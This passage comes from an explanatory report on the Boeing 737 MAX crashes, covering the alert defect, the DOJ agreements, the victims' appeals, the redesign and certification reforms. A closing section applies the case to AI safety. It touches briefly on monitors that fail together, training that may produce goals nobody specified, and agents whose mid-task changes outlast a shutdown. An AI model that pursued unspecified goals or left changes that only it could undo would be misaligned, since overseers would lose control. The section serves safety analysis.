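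The House committee traced the defect to a software fix. In January 2014 Boeing's requirements made the alert depend on the dial. The supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, questioned this, and in November Boeing said the two should be independent. In May 2015 Boeing reported a separate bug, in which the alert could appear when the aircraft had flagged a sensor's data as invalid. Collins fixed the bug by making the software check that the dial was displayed, which made the alert depend on the dial again. Boeing tested the fix in July and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

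Boeing found the defect in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. After an internal review, it concluded that the aircraft was safe without the alert and postponed the correction until 2020, when it expected to introduce a larger model, the MAX 10. In October 2017 one employee argued for a bulletin so that pilots would "know what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a manual that described and pictured a working alert. By the time of the crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work, and had not told the FAA or the airlines about the defect.

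Boeing argued that the alert was not a safety feature because it gave supplementary information and did not call for specific action by the crew. The company also blamed its supplier's software and said that senior leaders had not known of the problem before the crash. The FAA agreed in February 2019 that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition, but its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the committee that the alert was part of the approved design and so had to work on every aircraft. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had made a mistake.

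Boeing's argument that the inoperative angle-of-attack disagree alert did not affect safety is stronger for pilots than for mechanics. A working alert would have come on during flight 043. If the captain had logged it, the engineer in Jakarta would have had to measure the sensor's angle and would probably have found the fault that night.

### The 2021 settlement and Forkner's trial

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, for deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. The agreement set penalties and compensation totalling $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines that had lost money while their aircraft were grounded, and Boeing could deduct what it had already paid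 them. Another $500 million was for the families of those killed in the two crashes. The fine was $243.6 million, which equalled Boeing's estimated saving from avoiding simulator training and was the lowest in a range that went up to $487.2 million.

The department did not require an independent monitor because it judged that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not assisted it, and that other employees had told the FAA's certification staff about the low-speed change. It also credited Boeing's reforms, although it noted that Boeing had frustrated the investigation for the first six months. The House committee had described a much broader "culture of concealment". Much of what the committee criticized, such as keeping the ten-second test internal, broke no rule, so the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

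Prosecutors indicted Forkner in October 2021. His lawyers had already denied that he misled regulators, as Deccan Herald reported at the time of the settlement. In February 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor, in Fort Worth, dismissed two of the six counts, which alleged fraud involving aircraft parts, because he held that MCAS was not an aircraft part. Boeing had accepted in its settlement that it was. The remaining counts alleged wire fraud against airlines. At trial Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed, that his messages were about a malfunctioning simulator, and that the company and the government had made him a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him on 23 March 2022 after less than two hours. The verdict did not affect Boeing's admissions, so the company remained formally responsible for the deception, but no individual stands convicted of it.

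### Breach, a rejected plea and dismissal

The families learned of the 2021 settlement only when it became public. In February 2020 a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families contacted the Justice Department, which replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation and later apologized for an internal miscommunication. The department also believed that the passengers were not legally victims of the crime. O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that they were, because the crashes would not have happened without the conspiracy. In February 2023 he found that the department had violated the families' right to confer with prosecutors, but held that he could not review or change the agreement.

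On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. In May the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate compliance program. In the 2025 settlement, the department specified that Boeing had not sufficiently connected that program with its safety and quality work. Boeing said it had honored the terms.

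In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Families said the deal was too lenient and did not hold the company responsible for the deaths. O'Connor rejected it in December on narrower grounds. He objected to a provision on diversity in the choice of the monitor, and to the court's small role in choosing and supervising that monitor. He then set a trial for June 2025. On 29 May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, which required no guilty plea.

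| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | No | Yes | No |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None | None |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | No set sum | $455 million | $455 million |
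| Outside supervision | None; Boeing reports to the department | Independent monitor for three years | Compliance consultant chosen by Boeing |

The department argued that the new agreement secured money and reforms immediately and avoided the risk of losing at trial. Forkner's acquittal had shown that the risk was real. Some families supported the agreement or did not oppose it. Others said it betrayed the public interest, and Fortune (2025) reported that relatives urged O'Connor at a hearing in September to let the case continue. On 6 November 2025 he dismissed the charge. He found no bad faith by the department and said he had no authority to refuse, but Insurance Journal (2026) quoted him as writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

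### The families' appeal

At a hearing in February 2026, thirty-one families asked the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Prosecutors told the judges that they had sought and weighed the families' views for years, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). The court ruled against the families on 31 March (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

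The families objected that the department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without telling them. The judges held that this no longer mattered, since Boeing's breach had freed the department from the agreement. In 2023, the same court had refused to intervene because it was too early. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that his clients' challenge had first been "premature" and was then too late.

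The families said that prosecutors had misled them about the 2025 agreement in a video call in May of that year. They had understood that the department would sign only after O'Connor ruled on dismissal, and they believed that the deadline for bringing charges again had passed. The judges found that prosecutors had never promised to wait and that the agreement allowed a new prosecution if Boeing broke it. They also held that victims' rights law gave them no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

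The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether any court can set aside a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. No jury has heard the conspiracy charge against Boeing, and no appeals court has reviewed the reasons for dropping it. O'Connor's 2022 ruling that the conspiracy led to the deaths is the closest any court in the criminal case has come to deciding that question, but he was deciding who counted as a victim, not whether Boeing was guilty.

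Payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin on 1 September 2026, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). The article's source was an announcement by a law firm with 93 clients connected to the crashes. The estate of each of the 346 people killed receives an equal share, about $1.28 million.

### Investors and civil claims

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had misled investors. According to the commission, Boeing assured the public after the Lion Air crash that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found that MCAS needed fixing. Neither Boeing nor Muilenburg admitted or denied the findings. In 2021 Boeing's directors had settled a shareholder lawsuit over their oversight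 of safety for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

The families' own lawsuits, most of them in federal court in Chicago, took different courses for the two crashes. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines cases, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages, which left only the amount of compensation to settle or decide at trial. In November 2025 the first jury to decide one of these cases awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant.

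Boeing made no such concession for Lion Air. It settled most of those claims early and confidentially, and said in July 2020 that it had resolved more than 90% of the wrongful-death claims filed in Chicago. In December 2020 a judge held the Los Angeles lawyer Thomas Girardi in contempt for failing to pass on at least $2 million in settlement money to his Lion Air clients. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that the remaining plaintiffs had no right to a jury, because Flight 610 had crashed at sea and their claims fell under the US law on deaths on the high seas. Nearly all the claims have been settled, and no civil jury has heard the evidence on Boeing's responsibility for the Lion Air crash.

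## The second crash, the redesign and the lessons drawn, 2018 to 2026

### The decision to keep the MAX flying

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, warning that the "pitch trim system" could move the stabilizer nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse this with the trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they released them. Boeing directed pilots to the existing runaway stabilizer checklist and did not mention MCAS by name. It also listed the AOA DISAGREE alert as a possible sign of the fault, but only, as the House Transportation Committee noted, "if AOA indicator option is installed". Until then, Boeing had not told airlines without the optional indicator that their alert did not work.

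The FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines three days to add the procedure to their flight manuals. The agency described the fault as an unsafe condition that could lead to "possible impact with terrain" and the directive as an interim action. It estimated the cost at $3,825 for all 45 US-registered aircraft, based on one hour's work on each manual. Airlines could keep flying the MAX in the meantime. Boeing first used the name MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November. At a meeting on 27 November, its representatives told the American Airlines pilots' union that they were considering changes to the software, such as letting MCAS activate only once.

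On 3 December FAA staff reviewed an internal risk estimate. It predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, with about 2,900 deaths, if nobody corrected MCAS. The public learned of it a year later, at a congressional hearing. The estimate covers several decades and a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built, and works out at roughly one crash every two or three years. It did not forecast the risk during the months Boeing needed to rewrite the software. The FAA was counting on the new procedure to keep the risk down during those months, but the second crash came 132 days after the first. The procedure relied on pilots again, even though the first crash had cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about them.

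### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a MAX 8 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. Within seconds the reading from the left vane jumped to about 75 degrees, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, the autopilot disconnected and MCAS ran for nine seconds, moving the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain trimmed back only slightly, and a second MCAS command moved the stabilizer to 0.4. He then trimmed it back to 2.3 units, and the first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, called for the cutout switches.

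The Ethiopian crew used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated, and the next MCAS command had no effect. The crew of Flight 043, who had never heard of MCAS, had taken three minutes and 40 seconds. The November warning probably helped the Ethiopian crew recognize the fault.

But the stabilizer was still far too nose-down, and the engines were still at takeoff thrust. As the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. The cutout switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. On older 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands, but on the MAX each switch cut off both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric trim. After more than two and a half minutes of pulling on the column, the crew apparently turned the power back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs.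 MCAS then ran for five seconds, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone aboard.

The procedure Boeing and the FAA had circulated included a note that pilots "can" use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches. It did not warn that the hand wheel might be unusable at high speed if they skipped this step. The crew followed the main instruction without completing the step that looked optional, and ended up in a situation the procedure had not prepared them for.

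In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who never reduced thrust. It also thought that a bird had probably struck the vane, while the Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault. The criticism about thrust is fair, since the plane's speed made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. Even so, the crew quickly found the right checklist, which is more than the people at Boeing who criticized the Lion Air pilots had asked of them.

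### The grounding and the redesign

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its MAX aircraft the same day, and China's regulator grounded the country's fleet on 11 March. The FAA published a notice that day defending the aircraft's airworthiness, but it grounded the MAX on 13 March, after 51 other regulators had acted. It cited satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that the two crashes were similar. The FAA's order and its foreign equivalents stopped all 387 MAX aircraft that Boeing had delivered. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months.

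Boeing had started work on new MCAS software soon after the Lion Air crash. The work took longer than planned, partly because testing exposed other problems. In June 2019, FAA pilots simulated a processor fault in a flight control computer and found that the fault could move the stabilizer without MCAS. Before an aircraft could return to service, FAA (2020) required new flight-control and display software, new crew procedures, rerouted stabilizer wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a check flight. The main changes address the faults of the original design as follows.

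| Original fault | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one vane | The software compares both vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS started again after each use of the trim switches | MCAS activates once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
| Successive commands could drive the stabilizer to its limit | The limit on MCAS leaves pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone |
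| One computer could move the stabilizer unchecked | The two flight control computers check each other |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert needed an optional dial | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A miscalibrated vane passed its checks | Airlines had to test the sensors before returning each aircraft to service |
| Pilots' manuals and training left out MCAS | The manuals describe it, and every MAX pilot trains in a simulator |

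The first three changes overlap, and any one of them would probably have prevented both crashes. With only two vanes, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty vane, so it disables MCAS. That is acceptable only because pilots can fly the MAX safely without it. The wiring change, which was unrelated to MCAS, reduced the risk of a short circuit running the trim motor.

The 2020 changes still left pilots with much of the confusion that the NTSB had criticized. A false reading from one vane could no longer trigger MCAS, but it could still set off the stick shaker and corrupt the airspeed and altitude displays. Boeing developed a further system for the MAX 10, the largest model, to deal with this. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected in particular circumstances.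 For example, a vane should swing up briefly as the nose rises at takeoff and settle near zero once the aircraft gains speed. Another monitor checks for signs of a bird strike, in which the reading jumps and the vane's heater loses current. Both happened on Flight 302. When a monitor finds a fault, the software blocks the data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message identifies the faulty vane.

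Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for failed vanes and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure that have already happened, but weaker evidence that they can catch new ones. As a backup, pilots get a switch that Canada's regulator had demanded for silencing a false stick shaker.

### The 2020 law and what has come of it

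In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Three of its provisions deal directly with how MCAS got through certification:

- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew. This includes how the system can fail, and the manufacturer must report later changes.
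- The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about pilots behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature to the manufacturer.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and supervisors may not interfere with their work.

The first provision would have covered both MCAS and its extension to low speeds. The second would have required the FAA to look at the four-second response time.

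The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that employees who did work on the FAA's behalf could still face retaliation. In August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on hazard classes, 23 years after the industry working group recommended the change.

The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, a deadline that the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were going to miss. Congress waived the requirement for both models that month but required safety retrofits in exchange, as Air Freight News reported in *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the terms. Starting one year after the MAX 10's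 certification, every new MAX must have the improved angle-of-attack system and a means of silencing false stall and overspeed warnings, and starting three years after it, every MAX in operation must have both.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. It reported that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). On the original MAX, it had delegated much of the equivalent work. The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the law's full requirements, although "full" is an overstatement given the waiver. Its approval set the deadlines for the retrofits, which are October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service. The last MAX could therefore receive the improved sensor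 system 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, the final confirmation that each one is safe to operate. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks, and because their inspections produced comparable findings, the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Those findings are some evidence of production quality but very little evidence about design, because an inspector who checked the Lion Air aircraft against its approved design would have found nothing wrong with MCAS.

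A software fault unrelated to MCAS delayed the MAX 10 that autumn. It was in the flight management computer, which handles navigation, not in the flight control computers. AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX* traces it to two recent software versions. If pilots abandoned a precision approach and then changed the programmed route, they could temporarily lose automated vertical guidance. Boeing had told operators about the fault in August. On 2 October an FAA panel found that it was not a safety concern because "pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the indications to them are clear (quoted in New Vision's *US regulator finds Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'*, 2026). Pilots would not have had clear indications when a false reading triggered MCAS.

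### The case in writing on AI

In 2020 the radiologists John Mongan and Marc Kohli drew five lessons from the crashes for medical AI, including that staff need to know when an automated system is operating and to train for its failures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, used the MAX as an example of competition undermining safety, describing a company hurrying to match Airbus. Competition did shape the aircraft, but haste explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing had more than five years between launching the MAX and certifying it, and its test pilot took ten seconds to respond to MCAS in the second of those years. Boeing's desire to avoid simulator training, and the money that depended on avoiding it, explain more of how the company handled such warnings.

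The most familiar lesson is the danger of relying on one sensor, which engineers usually address with redundancy. But redundancy may not be enough. The two resolvers in the Lion Air vane gave matching readings, and both were wrong. A second check helps only if it can fail independently of the first. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another that shares its training data or design, since both may well make the same mistakes.

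Boeing also made MCAS more powerful after its first assessment. It may have rated the stronger version again in a simulator, but it did not redo the safety analysis. An AI developer does something similar when it gives an existing model access to new tools, or lets it act without approval, and relies on tests from before the change. When developers change what a system can do, they should analyze its possible failures again, including those that looked harmless when it could do less.

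Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard against MCAS without telling them about it. Mongan and Kohli were right to ask for disclosure, but disclosure alone was not enough, since the Ethiopian crew had been warned and still died. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to deal with the rest, including rare emergencies for which automation gives them little practice. A company that relies on human supervisors to catch an AI system's errors needs to test whether ordinary supervisors can do so in time, with the alarms and distractions of a real failure, which Boeing's 2012 simulator sessions left out.

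The record supports the criticism that information did not reach the people who needed it, either from the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA or between offices of the FAA itself. This is narrower than the argument the case is often cited for, that developers should not certify their own work. Outside evaluation of AI systems could suffer the same communication failures if the developer decides what the evaluator sees, or if the findings never reach the people who decide on release.

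All these parallels concern how an organization specifies, discloses and checks a system, and they do not extend far into the system's own behavior. MCAS was a fixed control law, a short set of rules that engineers wrote and could read. It learned nothing and had no model of the pilots. Engineers could have predicted what it did on both flights by feeding a false reading into a simulator. The developer of a large neural network has no such rules to consult, because the network's behavior comes from training. A central worry in AI safety is that training may produce goals that nobody specified, and the MAX is no evidence for or against that. If anything, it shows how much can go wrong in the easier case, where the system does exactly what its designers wrote down.

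Pilots could override MCAS, as both Lion Air crews showed, but people retelling the story sometimes say they could not, which makes the software sound more like a disobedient AI than it was. The error may come from the fact that pulling back on the column had no effect on MCAS and the trim switches only interrupted it. It is also wrong to blame the crashes on a coding bug, since the code matched its requirements, or to say that the MAX had only one angle-of-attack sensor.

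On Flight 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left in place the nose-down trim it had already applied. They also disabled the electric motor that the pilots needed to undo that trim. An operator who switches off an AI agent partway through a task could face the same problem if the agent has already made changes that only its own tools can reverse.
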